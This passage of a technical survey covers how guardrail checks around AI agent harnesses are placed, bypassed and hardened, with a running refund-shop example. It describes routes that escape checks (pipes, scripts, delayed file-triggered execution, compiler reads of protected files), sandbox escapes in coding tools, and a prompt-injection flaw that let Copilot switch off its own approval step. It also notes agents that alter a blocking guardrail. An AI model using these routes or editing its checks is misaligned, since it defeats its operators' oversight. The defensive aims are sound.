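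| Operating-system kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A gateway is a proxy between the harness and its tool servers. It can read the whole request, including the function name and arguments, but only for calls that the harness sends through it. Many tool servers run as child processes of the harness and exchange text with it through pipes, which bypass the gateway. The harness also writes files and starts programs without going through the gateway. In the shop, a gateway in front of the refund server would check every refund request but miss the script.

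The harness's permission checks cover every tool it dispatches, including tools on local servers. The count of five is generous in including programs started through a tool call. They are included because the harness checks the command that starts them, but that command, like any shell command, may not reveal what the program will do.

Five routes bypass every placement outside the kernel:

- When the harness opens a file or connection itself, there is no separate dispatch for a check to intercept.
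- Traffic to a helper on the same machine passes neither the gateway nor the harness's dispatcher.
- A scheduler carries out its tasks later, in a process that the harness did not start.
- A background program can do new things after the harness has checked its launch.
- A tool server's request to the harness travels in the opposite direction from the calls that the checks examine.

Combining a gateway with permission checks covers none of these five routes, since each misses all of them. A kernel check covers more because programs need the kernel to open files, start other programs and make connections. The only route in the table that it certainly misses is a tool whose effect stays in the harness's memory. It may also miss work handed to a scheduler, which it catches only if the eventual action crosses a point that the check monitors.

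The kernel covers more routes but has less information about each. It can report that a process opened a certain file or contacted a certain address, but not which tool call or session was responsible. In the designs that Toyoda and colleagues compare, it doesn't record the content either, so a kernel check could detect a connection to the payment service but not whether the refund was 45 dollars or 450. It also picks up activity from every unrelated program on the machine. Tether's abstract actions, such as copy and upload, recover some of the missing meaning.

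### What happened in the runs

To test the predictions, Toyoda and colleagues built all eight arrangements and replayed the same 15 recorded actions in each, without a model, so that every run was identical. A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened, and the researchers compared its record with the control's log. They started each run only after the control had refused a test action that the policy prohibited, because a control that was still starting up could have looked like one that the actions bypassed.

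The 15 actions covered only four of the 15 routes: tool-server calls over HTTP, tool-server calls through pipes, direct operations by the harness, and direct network connections. Seven were tool calls, and the other eight wrote files, started processes, opened connections or accessed credentials.

The HTTP gateway checked only the HTTP tool calls. Blocking direct network access also prevented two connections, as the kernel sensor confirmed. Permission checks and a gateway together evaluated all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect without any policy decision.

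The kernel run used ActPlane, a research system that enforces policies inside Linux. It checked seven actions, allowing six and killing one. It missed eight, which were all seven tool calls and one network message of a type ActPlane does not monitor. The kernel can observe the tool calls, but ActPlane had no hook, or monitoring point, for them. The 13 routes in the table are therefore the most a kernel check could cover, and an actual product may cover far fewer.

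The harness and ActPlane missed nearly opposite sets of actions, so together they would have checked 14 of the 15, although the researchers did not run that combination. They recommend combining controls at different layers, which raises a separate problem, since two checks may disagree about the same action.

ActPlane also loaded on only one of the three kernel versions the researchers tried. A team that updates its servers could lose the control without changing its policy, so the test that ActPlane blocks a forbidden action should run at every start-up, not only in an experiment.

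The runs matched the predictions for the four routes they tested, and two independent harnesses gave the same results for the HTTP gateway. The other 11 routes were analyzed but not tested. They include programs started through a tool call, which coding agents use constantly. "Checked" means only that the control evaluated the action, so a gateway with a policy that allows everything would get the same score as one with a good policy.

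### Checks on tool calls against checks in the kernel

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) run a larger test of the two placements in *ActPlane*. ActPlane follows the agent and every process the agent starts, and labels files and processes to track what has influenced them. It can therefore enforce a rule such as "run the tests before committing", even if the commit happens inside a script.

The researchers took 38 rules from the instruction files of real software projects. For each rule, an AI agent produced two runs that followed the rule and three that broke it. One violation used a direct tool call, another used a script the agent had written, and the third hid the forbidden action in a file that seemed to serve a harmless purpose.

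ActPlane detected 77.2% of the 114 violations. Three tool-call checks, one that matched text patterns, one that used a language model, and one that tracked data flow between tools, detected between 34 and 40%. All the systems did about equally well on direct violations. The tool-call checks detected almost none of the hidden violations, because the tool call itself contained nothing forbidden.

Many of ActPlane's remaining errors came from its rules, which a language model had translated from English. Some translations were too narrow. After the model revised the rules once using evidence of the misses, detection rose to 94.7%. That figure is optimistic because it comes from the same runs that revealed the misses. ActPlane also intervened wrongly in 18 of the 76 compliant runs, usually because a rule was too broad. The tool-level checks did so in 24 to 28 of them.

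In another test, ActPlane stopped 78 of 106 tasks in which an unprotected agent had done something unsafe. It missed the other 28 because the harm was in chat messages, in the content of a file, or inside a service, such as a change to a database. A check in the kernel of the agent's machine is poorly suited to interpreting changes inside a service, because it has access mainly to the traffic. The shop's refund also happens inside a service, which is a reason to put the gate at the payment service.

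### Permission rules and the sandbox

Even within one harness, a check's position affects what reaches it. *When Routine Operations Break Architectural Pattern Relationships in LLM Agent Harnesses* (2026) examines Permission Reviewer, a check for the coding agent opencode. If a user saves a rule allowing certain edits, Permission Reviewer's filter then excludes those edits from review. The user may have meant to stop the permission questions, but saving the rule also removes the check for those edits.

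When the study widened the filter, the reviewer evaluated all six later edits in each of two processes, but it prompted the user again about edits that the saved rule allowed. A separate check placed just before the tool runs covered more edits, including one that opencode's configuration forbids. That check could not prompt the user, so it had to refuse any edit it would otherwise have asked about.

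*The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) lists the routes by which the content of a protected file can reach the model. Roy, a researcher at the University of Iowa, uses Claude Code on a fluid-flow simulator that has some confidential source files. The compiler has to read these files to build the program, but the agent must not, because anything it reads goes into a transcript that leaves the machine.

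Claude Code has two mechanisms that can refuse such a read. Its permission rules match the text of a command or a file path. Its sandbox limits which paths shell commands, and the programs they start, can open. Roy classified 15 ways of reading a file, which are a different list from the 15 routes in *guardscope*:

| What covers the route | Number of routes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Permission rules and sandbox | 2 | An ordinary command that prints the file |
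| Sandbox only | 7 | A short program that opens the file |
| Permission rules only | 1 | Claude Code's built-in file-reading tool |
| Neither | 5 | The compiler, in a mode that prints source code |

Neither mechanism is enough alone, and using both still leaves five routes to the file: the compiler, a build script that prints the file, the version-control system's stored copy, a tool server, and a hook. In each case, the agent gets a permitted program to read the file for it. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy because it uses its own authority for someone who lacks it.

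The third row also shows that one of the five routes in *guardscope* is debatable. Toyoda and colleagues use Claude Code's file tools as an example of direct operations that bypass every check outside the kernel, but according to Roy, Claude Code's permission rules apply to those tools. The rules can refuse the call that leads to a file operation, although they don't observe the operation itself.

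Roy built most of the table by reasoning from the configuration, the vendor's documentation and the behavior of the shell. Roy saw Claude Code refuse two of the routes in practice and did not run the other 13. Nobody else classified the routes independently. The table is a good list of things to test, but it can't show how often an attack would succeed.

Adding more command names to the permission rules was not enough to close every route. Over five weeks, Roy expanded the list from 14 rules to 586. The four revisions added 118, 13, 4 and finally no new command names. Even so, the last revision had to fix 15 commands that the rules had blocked for the protected folder but not for an individual protected file. Adding names also couldn't close the compiler route, because the build needs the compiler.

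A check in the kernel would cover this route but would not solve the problem by itself. ActPlane would pass the agent's restrictions on to every program the agent starts, including the compiler, so the build would fail. If the policy made an exception for the compiler, the agent could use that exception to print the file.

Roy argues that a full solution must check the file as it opens, identify which program is reading it, and stop that program from passing its permission to others. It must also prevent the agent from gaining the permission by starting the program, and limit what the program returns. A simpler approximation is to run the build under a separate account and send the agent only filtered results. The filter then becomes the main protection, and it is hard to decide whether it should let compiler errors through, because they quote lines of source code but the agent can't repair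 its mistakes without them.

### Blocking and testing the other routes

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, presents SoundGate, a gate outside the harness that must admit each effect before it happens. Khan built it after testing six agent frameworks. In all five that can hold an action for approval beforehand, a parallel action could take effect during the pause. An external gate can hold both actions, provided that both reach it. Khan compares several ways of making sure that they do:

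| Method | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A wrapper around each tool | Tools that somebody has wrapped | Tools that somebody forgot |
| A program that searches the code for unwrapped calls | Direct calls to known functions | Calls chosen while the program runs, and outside libraries |
| An isolated network in which only the gate is reachable | All network traffic from the tool process | Shared files, local channels and shared memory |
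| A kernel filter on network addresses | Connections and messages to any address except the gate's | Shared files, local channels and shared memory |
| A kernel filter on other system calls | File writes, local channels and shared memory | Channels that the filter's profile permits |

The first two methods depend on developers. If a developer forgets to wrap a tool, it works normally and nobody notices that its effects never reach the gate, so the omission fails open. Under network isolation, the same tool can connect only to the gate, so it produces an error the first time someone uses it, and the developer has to find out why. Saltzer and Schroeder saw the same advantage in fail-safe defaults, which here apply to the check's coverage instead of its policy.

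When Khan tested the isolated network, the kernel blocked an unwrapped tool's outside connection, but requests through the gate still worked. To test the other channels, Khan had a stand-in tool try to write a file, open a local connection and create shared memory. All three attempts succeeded without the kernel filter and failed with it.

A failed attempt proves little if it would have failed without the block, as a connection to a mistyped address might. A useful test shows that the route works with the block removed, that it fails with the block in place, and that the approved route still works. Khan's test of file permissions also begins by confirming that the kernel enforces them, so a machine without that feature cannot pass.

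Yu used the same method for delegation. In Metis, a child agent receives a copy of the parent's permission gate and a shorter list of tools. In the test, the child could not produce the forbidden effect with these protections in place, but could once Yu removed both. Because Yu removed them together, the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

The agents in Khan's network tests followed scripts and did not call a live model, so Khan could cut off the outside network completely. A real deployment usually can't do this because the harness has to contact its model provider, and that connection can also carry data out. One solution is to keep the harness outside the isolated network and run only the tools inside it, but the harness's own file and network operations then need separate protection.

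### Effects that happen later

A trusted program that pays refunds every night creates a route that a check on the agent's actions can easily miss. Suppose the agent is allowed to edit the refund spreadsheet and adds a $450 refund. No money moves at that point. Hours later, the program reads the spreadsheet and pays the refund. The agent never contacted the payment service and may no longer be running by then.

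Coding tools contain many programs that act on files. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, report seven findings in the coding tools Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity. In almost every case, instead of breaking its sandbox, the agent wrote something that a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran, loaded or treated as safe. The researchers work for Pillar Security, which sells monitoring for such tools.

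The sandboxes protected the rest of the machine from the project folder, but programs outside the sandbox also read that folder. Editors and version-control tools read settings files there that specify how to build, test or inspect a project, so a settings file can have the same effect as a command. Developers have relied on this for years, assuming that a person wrote the settings and somebody reviewed them.

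The seven findings also had other causes. Some sandboxes allowed everything their designers had not thought to forbid. Some lists of safe commands identified commands only by name, without restricting their arguments. In several products, the agent could also send its requests through a background service that had more authority than it did.

The vendors fixed most of the flaws. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google rated the two Antigravity findings as hard to exploit and did not patch them. An attack would require the developer to trust a malicious project or the agent to follow instructions hidden in one. That requirement is a real but weak obstacle, because people use the tool to work on other people's code.

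A builder can find delayed routes by asking what the agent may write, which programs read it, and which of those programs can act outside the agent's policy. Cohen and colleagues recommend requiring approval before an agent changes a file that can trigger execution and, where possible, running the programs that read such files under the agent's restrictions. They also recommend recording whether a person or an agent created each file.

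*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) builds a similar distinction into the check. Its system treats program code, build settings and installation scripts as effects that need authorization, even though the agent is only writing text. The agent may copy untrusted text into a field such as a comment, where it has no effect. The text counts as untrusted again when another program that can take actions reads the comment.

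In 400 test episodes with code repositories, Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorized effects, and the agent completed 231 tasks safely. The guarantee applies only where the action passes through the check and somebody has classified every field. If nobody has identified the shop's spreadsheet as a payment instruction, the guarantee does not cover it.

A gate at the payment service helps here because the nightly program's request has to pass through it too. But the request would come from a trusted accounting program, which may have permission to pay larger sums. To apply the agent's limit, the gate needs information showing that the agent wrote that row. The shop could record the author of each row, or stop the agent from editing the spreadsheet.

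### What a claim of full coverage must specify

Son (2026) built a check into the kernel of Anima OS, an experimental operating system for agents. The first version of the paper, *Governed MCP*, claimed that the check covered all 123 paths. In July 2026, in a rare public correction, Son withdrew the claim after a new test program listed 59 paths and showed that the check covered 43 of them.

Of the other 16 paths, five only read descriptive information, five touch no protected resource, and six reach protected resources without a check. Excluding the ten harmless paths raises the check's coverage from 73% to 88% (43 of 49). Neither percentage is a good measure of safety, because an attacker needs only one suitable route and can choose from the six gaps, which include the system calls for fetching data and sending messages.

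Son now claims complete mediation for the functions available to agents in the system's sandbox and for the system's registered tools, provided the sandbox works correctly. This claim is narrower than the original, but other people can check it. Son also lists the six system calls that still need work.

Other builders limit their claims in similar ways. Zheng and colleagues promise that ActPlane checks every event that reaches one of its configured hooks, but this promise doesn't cover events without a hook. Khan distinguishes "network-complete" coverage, in which every network effect of a confined process must pass the gate, from "environment-complete" coverage, which also includes files, local channels and shared memory. Network-complete coverage is enough for an agent that can do harm only over the network, but not for one that can edit the refund spreadsheet.

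In practice, "always invoked" can be true of a stated class of effects under stated conditions. The shop might claim that no refund caused by the agent leaves the account without a verdict from the gate. This would hold provided that only the gate has the payment key, the agent's tools can't reach the payment service by another path, and the agent can't edit any file from which another program makes payments. The claim would not cover a rude message to a customer or a leaked address.

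The trusted computing base includes everything that enforces those conditions, including the network settings and file permissions. The shop should repeat its tests whenever it adds a tool, updates the harness or connects a new program to the agent's files. If an engineer copies the payment key back into the agent's settings file to investigate a fault, the claim becomes false, even though the gate's code and policy have not changed.

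## Making sure that what was approved is what runs

Suppose the shop has closed the other routes, and every refund now goes through the gate at the payment service. A staff member rejects the 450-dollar request. That decision can be correct and still have no effect, because the payment code may ignore it or may already have issued the refund. The request may also change between the check and the payment. If the staff member approves the request instead, the approved action may trigger others that weren't in the request.

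### A denial that nobody read

The browser agent skyvern runs a policy check, but the check has no effect because the code that clicks never reads the policy engine's verdict. Weng and colleagues tested skyvern with a live model and attacker-controlled content. The policy engine denied the click in all five runs, but the attack still succeeded in four. The researchers attribute the one failure to a flag on a link to another site.

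To test for this fault, a developer can set the decision point to deny everything, request a harmless click and check whether the page changes. Weng and colleagues wrote a patch that enforced the missing constraint, and the original attack then failed. In a stricter design, the clicking function would accept only an approval object that the decision point creates, so code that skipped the check would have no valid object to pass.

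### Guardrails that run alongside the agent

A guardrail check can also finish too late to prevent an action. In the OpenAI Agents SDK, a library for building agents, input guardrails check the user's message and stop the agent with an error if they find a problem. By default, these guardrails start alongside the model and its tool calls, according to OpenAI's documentation for the JavaScript version. Developers can instead choose a blocking mode, in which the guardrail finishes before the agent starts.

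The parallel mode is faster because the agent doesn't wait for the guardrail's check. But suppose the check takes two seconds, the model requests a 150-dollar refund after one second, and the payment goes through half a second later. The guardrail correctly flags the message and stops the agent, but only after the money has gone, so it detects the breach without preventing the refund.

OpenAI's guide recommends the blocking mode when starting the agent would be too costly or risky, and the parallel mode when speed matters more than avoiding "speculative work". The parallel mode is reasonable if that work is a few wasted tokens or a database lookup, but an agent that can pay, send or delete needs a check that finishes before it acts. A compromise is to start the model at once but hold its first tool call that has side effects until the check finishes. Even a blocking input guardrail is a poor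 substitute for a check on actions, because it checks the user's message, not the tool call, and runs only for the first agent in a workflow.

### Time of check and time of use

Security engineers use the term "time-of-check to time-of-use problem" for the gap between a check and the action it permits. The problem affected system-call wrappers, an earlier kind of guardrail that intercepted a program's requests to the operating system, checked their arguments and passed on the permitted ones. To open a file, a program tells the kernel where in memory to find the file's name. The wrapper read the name and approved it, and the kernel then read it again. Between the two reads, another thread of the same program could replace the name.

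Tal Garfinkel's *Traps and Pitfalls* (2003) described such races among the problems of building a sandbox from system-call wrappers. A file path can also lead to a different file without its text changing, if somebody replaces a folder along the path with a link. Robert Watson's *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (2007) demonstrated working attacks on three wrapper systems. The same races could make an audit log wrong, because the logging code and the kernel read the arguments at different moments. A faster wrapper would only have shortened the gap between its check and the kernel's read. Checking the kernel's own copy removes the gap for the arguments themselves, because the program can't change that copy.

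The gap between approval request and execution can be much longer in agent guardrails, because a person may take twenty minutes to answer. Another tool call may edit a deployment script after the developer sees it and before it runs. The harness can avoid running the edited script by running a stored copy of what it showed the developer, or by checking just before it starts the script that the file's hash (a short fingerprint of its contents) still matches that of the version shown.

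The facts behind an approval can change even if the request is frozen. While the refund waits, a colleague may refund the same camera by telephone, and paying the approved request would then bring the total refunded above what the customer paid. The gate therefore has to check its rules again when it releases the money, and the payment service should perform the final comparison and the payment as a single operation that no other refund can interrupt.

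### Four properties of a stop

Agent frameworks, the libraries from which developers build harnesses, offer approval pauses, cancellation and time limits. Khan set out four properties that people would expect from them:

- **Approval:** no effect that is subject to approval takes place between the pause and the decision.
- **Rejection:** a rejected effect never takes place.
- **Resumption:** each effect takes place at most once, even if the framework repeats a step.
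- **Cancellation and timeout:** once the caller learns that the run has stopped, no further effect takes place.

An effect takes place when the tool can no longer undo it, for instance when it hands an email over for delivery. Khan acknowledges that no framework formally specifies these properties. They come from feature names and from documentation such as OpenAI's guide, which tells developers that the run pauses until they approve or reject the call.

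Khan tested six frameworks with small programs that used no model, so chance did not affect the results. Ordinary functions replaced the tools and wrote to a log when a real effect would have happened. For each program, Khan decided beforehand what would count as a violation.

| Framework | Parallel action runs during an approval pause | Action repeats after resuming | Action lands despite cancellation | Action lands despite a timeout |
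|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes, on a separate thread | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, on a separate thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, on a separate thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, on a separate thread | No |
| CrewAI | Has no approval before the action | Not tested | Yes | Yes, and the caller has to wait for it |

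All five frameworks that can pause an action for approval let parallel actions run in the meantime. In the shop, the model might request the refund and, in the same turn, an email telling the customer that the money is on its way. Only the refund needs approval, so the framework pauses it and sends the email. If the staff member then rejects the refund, the customer already has an email promising it.

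The framework finishes the parallel action before it returns control to a reviewer, so a faster reviewer could not prevent it. In a demonstration, a real web request arrived 512 milliseconds before a scripted rejection.

Khan also generated 1,000 random workflows for LangGraph. All 577 actions scheduled in the same step as the approval ran during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps did, nor did any of the 363 actions placed after the approval. A developer can therefore protect an action in LangGraph by placing the approval before it.

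The repeated actions occur because LangGraph resumes by rerunning the interrupted step from its beginning, as its documentation explains, so anything the step did before asking for approval happens twice. The frameworks without this fault keep a record of finished work. Clicking "cancel" may not stop a tool, because Python can interrupt some kinds of tool but not one that runs on a separate thread, and the person clicking cannot see which kind is running. The OpenAI SDK handles one such case sensibly by refusing to set a time limit on a tool that it cannot interrupt.

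### How often models trigger the leak

Khan next connected live models to LangGraph and gave them three tasks chosen because they tend to produce parallel calls. An action ran during the approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs.

| Model | Runs with a leak, out of 300 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 (44%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 (19%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 (9%) |
| DeepSeek | 0 |

The action leaked whenever a model produced the parallel plan, because the test workflow puts the approval on one branch and the consequential action on another. If a developer put the approval directly before the refund, the refund would wait, and only the actions parallel to it would run. The 215 leaks therefore mainly measure how often these models make parallel requests on these tasks.

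Khan's main test uses turns that combine a consequential action with a harmless lookup, but models rarely produced such turns on ordinary work. Khan recorded 431 turns with tool calls on τ-bench, a benchmark of retail and airline customer service. Of these, 71 included a consequential action, and none of the 71 also included a harmless lookup. GPT-4o requested two consequential actions together in 9 of its 52 turns that included a consequential action, while Claude never did.

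The result depends on the task. When Khan asked GPT-4o for two independent actions, such as deploying a program and notifying the team, the model requested both in a single turn in all 500 runs. About 39% of the retail tasks in τ-bench and 30% of the airline tasks need at least two consequential actions. An attacker can also induce such a plan. A hidden instruction to issue a refund did so in 121 of 400 runs across four models, and 95 of those 121 were with GPT-4o. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these rates may be wrong for current models, but the frameworks would handle the same plan the same way whichever model produced it.

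### SoundGate

Khan's repair is SoundGate, the external gate that admits each effect before it happens. A small wrapper around every tool sends the gate the run's identifier, a key that identifies the action, and whether the action needs approval. The gate then applies these rules in order:

1. If somebody has cancelled the run, refuse the action.
2. If the gate has already released this action, refuse it as a duplicate.
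3. If a person has rejected it, refuse it.
4. If it needs approval, hold it until the decision arrives.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The wrapper performs the action only after a release, and refuses if it cannot reach the gate. A cancelled tool may continue computing on its thread, but the first rule stops it from paying. With SoundGate, none of the 1,200 live runs leaked, and the gate blocked every violation the earlier tests had found in the six frameworks.

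SoundGate can release other actions while one waits for approval. If the shop has not marked the customer email as needing approval, the fifth rule releases it while the refund waits. To prevent this, the shop must mark the email too, or let the agent write it only after the refund has gone through.

The guarantee depends on complete mediation, which means every tool must submit its action before acting. The wrapper that does this takes 22 lines of Python, but Khan regards finding every tool that needs one as the real work of integration. Network isolation helps because it makes a tool without a wrapper fail visibly.

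The key must also stay the same when a framework repeats an action and differ between separate actions. If two separate refunds share a key, the gate refuses the second, and somebody will notice. If a repeated refund gets a new key, the gate treats it as a new action and may pay twice. Khan describes key mistakes as safe because the gate never releases one key twice in the same run, but this doesn't prevent duplicate payments under different keys.

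A key such as "refund" plus the order number also omits the amount, so it would stay the same if the amount changed from 45 to 450 dollars while the request waited. Khan describes computing the key from all the arguments instead, so that any change requires a new decision. The tested integrations used named keys.

The gate adds little delay. A request to it took about 53 microseconds in a local test and 1.1 milliseconds on τ-bench, where whole conversations lasted 30 to 40 seconds. The gate released all 20 legitimate actions in that test. Saving each decision to disk before answering, so that a crash can't erase it, raises the typical delay to between 7 and 11 milliseconds, and one gate handled about 12,000 actions per second with 128 clients. Twenty conversations are too few to show whether the gate affects how many tasks the agent completes.

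SoundGate's decision logic is small enough for the kind of analysis that Anderson required. Khan proved its safety properties in a simplified model, for any number of runs and actions. A model checker, which visits every state that a system can reach, examined 74.8 million states of a limited version and found no violation. To check that the real program matched the model, Khan ran 12 million random operations through both and got the same result from each every time. Another tool tested the possible orderings of two threads in the real code.

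This work uncovered two defects, which Khan repaired. If a tool resubmitted a held action and marked it as no longer needing approval, the gate released the action but kept the old request, so a later approval could release the action again. A late rejection could also mark an already released action as rejected. The proofs cover the model, and the program was strongly tested against the model but not proved to match it. Neither the proofs nor the tests cover a tool that never contacts the gate.

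### Approvals that cover unseen effects

Even if the harness runs exactly the command a person approved, the command may do more than the person saw. For example, `npm run build`, a common command in web development, runs whatever script the project has registered under the name "build". *Agent Approval Laundering* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared what approvals displayed with what the approved commands did.

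In one case, a coding agent asked for approval to install the packages of Vite, a popular web-development tool. The approval request showed the exact command, but the installation also triggered the project's post-install script, which wrote files the request had not mentioned. In another case, the request named a documentation tool but not the remote server that the tool contacted when called. A 123-byte configuration file would have shown the connection beforehand.

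The researchers sorted effects into six classes: starting processes, changing files, changing environment settings, using the network, using containers and using tool servers. They then counted how many of 111 approvals omitted at least one class of effect that the command produced.

| Information used | All 111 approvals | 60 test set-ups | 40 runs of shared tests in several coding agents | 11 runs on public projects |
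|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the approval stated | 40 | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| Plus what such commands usually do | 17 | 15 | 0 | 2 |
| Plus the project's own files | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |

Many of these omissions are harmless, since any developer expects an installation to write files. The study also doesn't show that 40 people approved something they would have refused. Only eight of the 40 cases had evidence that the approval process had permitted the command. The researchers could not fully link the approval, the exact project files and the recorded execution in any of the 40.

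Zhang and colleagues prepared two projects with the same `npm run build` command. In one, the build script wrote a file, and in the other it also made a network request. Their policy allowed the first and forbade the second. A check that receives only the command cannot be reliably right about both, however good its rules are, because it has the same input in each case and must either give the same answer or choose at random with the same odds.

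The check therefore needs to read the files that the command will use. Zhang and colleagues built a parser that reads them before approval, predicts the classes of effect the command will have, and stores the prediction with hashes of the files. If a file changes, the old approval no longer covers what will run, and the harness should require a new one. On 17 workflows from projects new to the parser, it predicted 93% of the effect classes on average, compared with 77% from the command alone. The number of undisclosed effects fell from ten to three.

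The drawback was that the policy required another approval in 17 of 18 cases, including nine in which the command did nothing beyond what its name suggested. A stricter rule, which the researchers tried afterwards on the same data, required one in only seven cases but let through two of the seven cases in which the command alone had left something out. The parser also has the usual limits of reading a program without running it. When the researchers rewrote the networked build script in five ways, a check based on the parser blocked three versions and allowed two.

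### Remembered approvals

Many coding agents let the user answer a permission prompt with "always allow". The harness then saves a rule, and later commands that match it run without a prompt. If a user always allows `npm run build`, the rule still matches after someone changes the build script. The agent itself may have changed the script, following instructions hidden in a web page.

Saltzer and Schroeder were skeptical of saving the results of permission checks, and wanted systems to update any saved results whenever a user's authority changed. With an agent, the meaning of a command may change, or an attacker may begin to steer the model, even though the user's permissions stay the same.

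Asking every time is not a good answer either, because people who see the same question all day stop reading it. A saved approval is safer if it covers a narrow action, includes hashes of the scripts that the action will run, and expires at the end of the task. A lasting rule suits reading a certain public file but not issuing refunds, since a staff member who approves 45 dollars for one order has not approved a refund for the next. The harness should mark a refund approval as used when it pays the refund, as SoundGate does by refusing a second release.

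### Holding effects until more is known

An approval question often comes before anyone can answer it well. In an example from *Kairos*, an agent sets up a code project by following a guide written by an attacker. One step in the guide is to install a hook, a script that runs whenever somebody saves a new version of the project. Many legitimate projects use hooks, so refusing them all would disrupt normal work, but allowing this one could leave an attacker's script in the project.

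Kairos postpones the decision. It runs the agent in a small virtual machine and controls the files and network traffic that leave that machine. Kairos refuses any effect that an operator's rule forbids. It releases any other effect if the values that steer it, such as a destination or a command, come from a source the operator trusts and the data is allowed to go to that destination. It holds the remaining effects while the agent continues.

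In the example, the hook at first exists only in a temporary copy of the project. When the agent saves a new version, the hook runs inside the virtual machine and tries to send out the user's private key, but the policy blocks the request. A second language model then reviews the user's task and what has happened so far, and discards the hook. A person could make this decision instead. If the model's reply doesn't parse or the call fails, Kairos rejects the held effects.

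This design also narrows the gap between check and use. Kairos holds the actual changed files and outgoing request, so it releases the same ones the reviewer approved. It must settle these held effects before anything that depends on them can leave the machine, and the prototype can keep only one group of effects open at a time.

Kairos reduced the success rate of attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark from 47.0% to 2.7% with GPT-4.1 as the agent. Without attacks, the agent completed 85.1% of its tasks, about as many as without Kairos. A version that refused every effect the policy could not approve by itself, instead of holding it for review, gave roughly the same protection, but the agent completed only 42.7% of its tasks. In a test with GPT-4o-mini, 8.8% of attacks succeeded when the attacker rewrote the hidden instructions over six rounds.

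Those tests did not cover the virtual machine, because the benchmarks simulate their tools in memory and the researchers had to connect Kairos through an adapter. The researchers measured delays separately, at about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 milliseconds per network request. The reviewing model increased token use by 17.7% in runs without attacks.

Holding effects also becomes harder as tasks grow longer. Kairos does not turn one approval into a general permission, so it may have to hold the next effect that uses the same untrusted value. On open-ended tasks under attack, agents kept 90% of their usual success when they continued past one held effect and 62% when they continued past two or more. The researchers suggest letting an approval cover later effects with the same origin and destination, but this would bring back some of the risk of a remembered approval.

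### Effects that cannot be held or undone

Whether a guardrail can wait depends on the action. Kairos distinguishes these cases:

| Action | What Kairos can do before deciding | What happens on release |
|---|---|---|
| Writing or deleting a project file | Apply the change to a copy that only the agent sees | Kairos changes the real project |
| Sending a request whose reply the agent does not need yet | Keep the request and give the agent a stand-in reply | The request leaves and Kairos cannot recall it |
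| Fetching information that the agent needs now | Nothing, so it must decide before sending | The request leaves and Kairos cannot recall it |
| Replying to the user | Nothing, since Kairos does not hold replies | The user reads the text |

Fetching a web page can leak stolen data, even though it looks harmless, because the server receives any data contained in the address. A stand-in reply can also contain an invented value that is useless for the agent's next step, such as the number of a newly created order, so Kairos has to decide before anything based on the stand-in can be sent out.

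Discarding a held change doesn't remove the stand-in reply from the model's context, so the agent still needs to be told that the change was refused. Khan points out a related limit of SoundGate. During a hold, other parts of the agent continue to read data and may plan with information that the pending decision will make out of date.

Some services split one action into several effects. A card payment may begin with an authorization, which reserves the money, and end with a capture, which collects it. SoundGate can require approval for each, but if a person approves the authorization and rejects the capture, the customer's money stays reserved until somebody cancels the authorization. Khan recommends attaching the approval to the irreversible phase. For the shop's refund, that is when the payment service sends the money, because getting it back depends on the customer.

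## Keeping the agent from changing the check

The shop's gate blocks a 450-dollar refund because a settings file sets the limit at 200 dollars. If the agent can edit that file, it can raise the limit to 500, request the refund again and get an approval that is correct under the new policy. The shop then loses the money even though the gate covered the route, returned a verdict and released exactly what it approved.

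Anderson's requirement that the check be tamperproof rules out letting the agent change it. A coding agent often runs under the developer's account, so it can alter whatever the developer can, including the harness, its settings and perhaps the guardrail. Even when it isn't under attack, an agent trying to get a build working may treat a guardrail that blocks it as a configuration fault and alter it.

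### What must be out of reach

A tamperproof check needs protection for more than its rules:

- **The policy.** This includes saved approvals and the setting that chooses between failing open and failing closed.
- **The code and the running process.** An agent that can't rewrite the check may still be able to replace a library it loads, or stop it. If the guardrail fails open, stopping the check is as good as rewriting it.
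- **Inputs and state.** The refund check relies on the recorded price and on a count of earlier refunds. An agent that can reset the count has no limit on refunds.
- **Credentials.** The payment key belongs here, as does any key with which the check signs its approvals.
- **The log.** An agent that can edit the log can hide what it did, unless the log is built to reveal changes and somebody looks.

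*Agenra* draws a similar boundary. Its agent may request tool calls but may not change the policy, register values or issue approvals.

Some designs rely on the agent to write rules. Zheng and colleagues want the agent to write some of ActPlane's rules because it knows the project and the task. They require that these rules never weaken constraints from a higher authority or affect other agents. If *A* is the set of actions that the administrator allows and *B* the set that the agent's own rules allow, the check should allow only *A* ∩ *B*, the actions in both. This set is never larger than *A*, so a bad rule from the agent can only block its own work.

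### Two agents that could change their own settings

In August 2025, *GitHub Copilot*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, described a flaw in GitHub's coding assistant. Copilot could edit the project's settings file, which included a setting that let it act without the user's approval. Hostile text in material that Copilot read could therefore make it turn off the approval step and then run commands on the developer's machine. The blog had reported the same pattern in another agent, Amp, a few days earlier.

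The vulnerability record, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025), rates the flaw as high severity and lists versions of Microsoft's Visual Studio 2022 before 17.14.12 as vulnerable. The next month, GitHub (2025) announced a further safeguard for the editor VS Code that makes agent mode ask the user before changing certain sensitive files. This returns the decision to the user, whom the agent can't edit. But the safeguard protects only the files on a list, and it relies on the user reading the question. The low catch rate among Anthropic's paid testers gives little reason to expect that users will.

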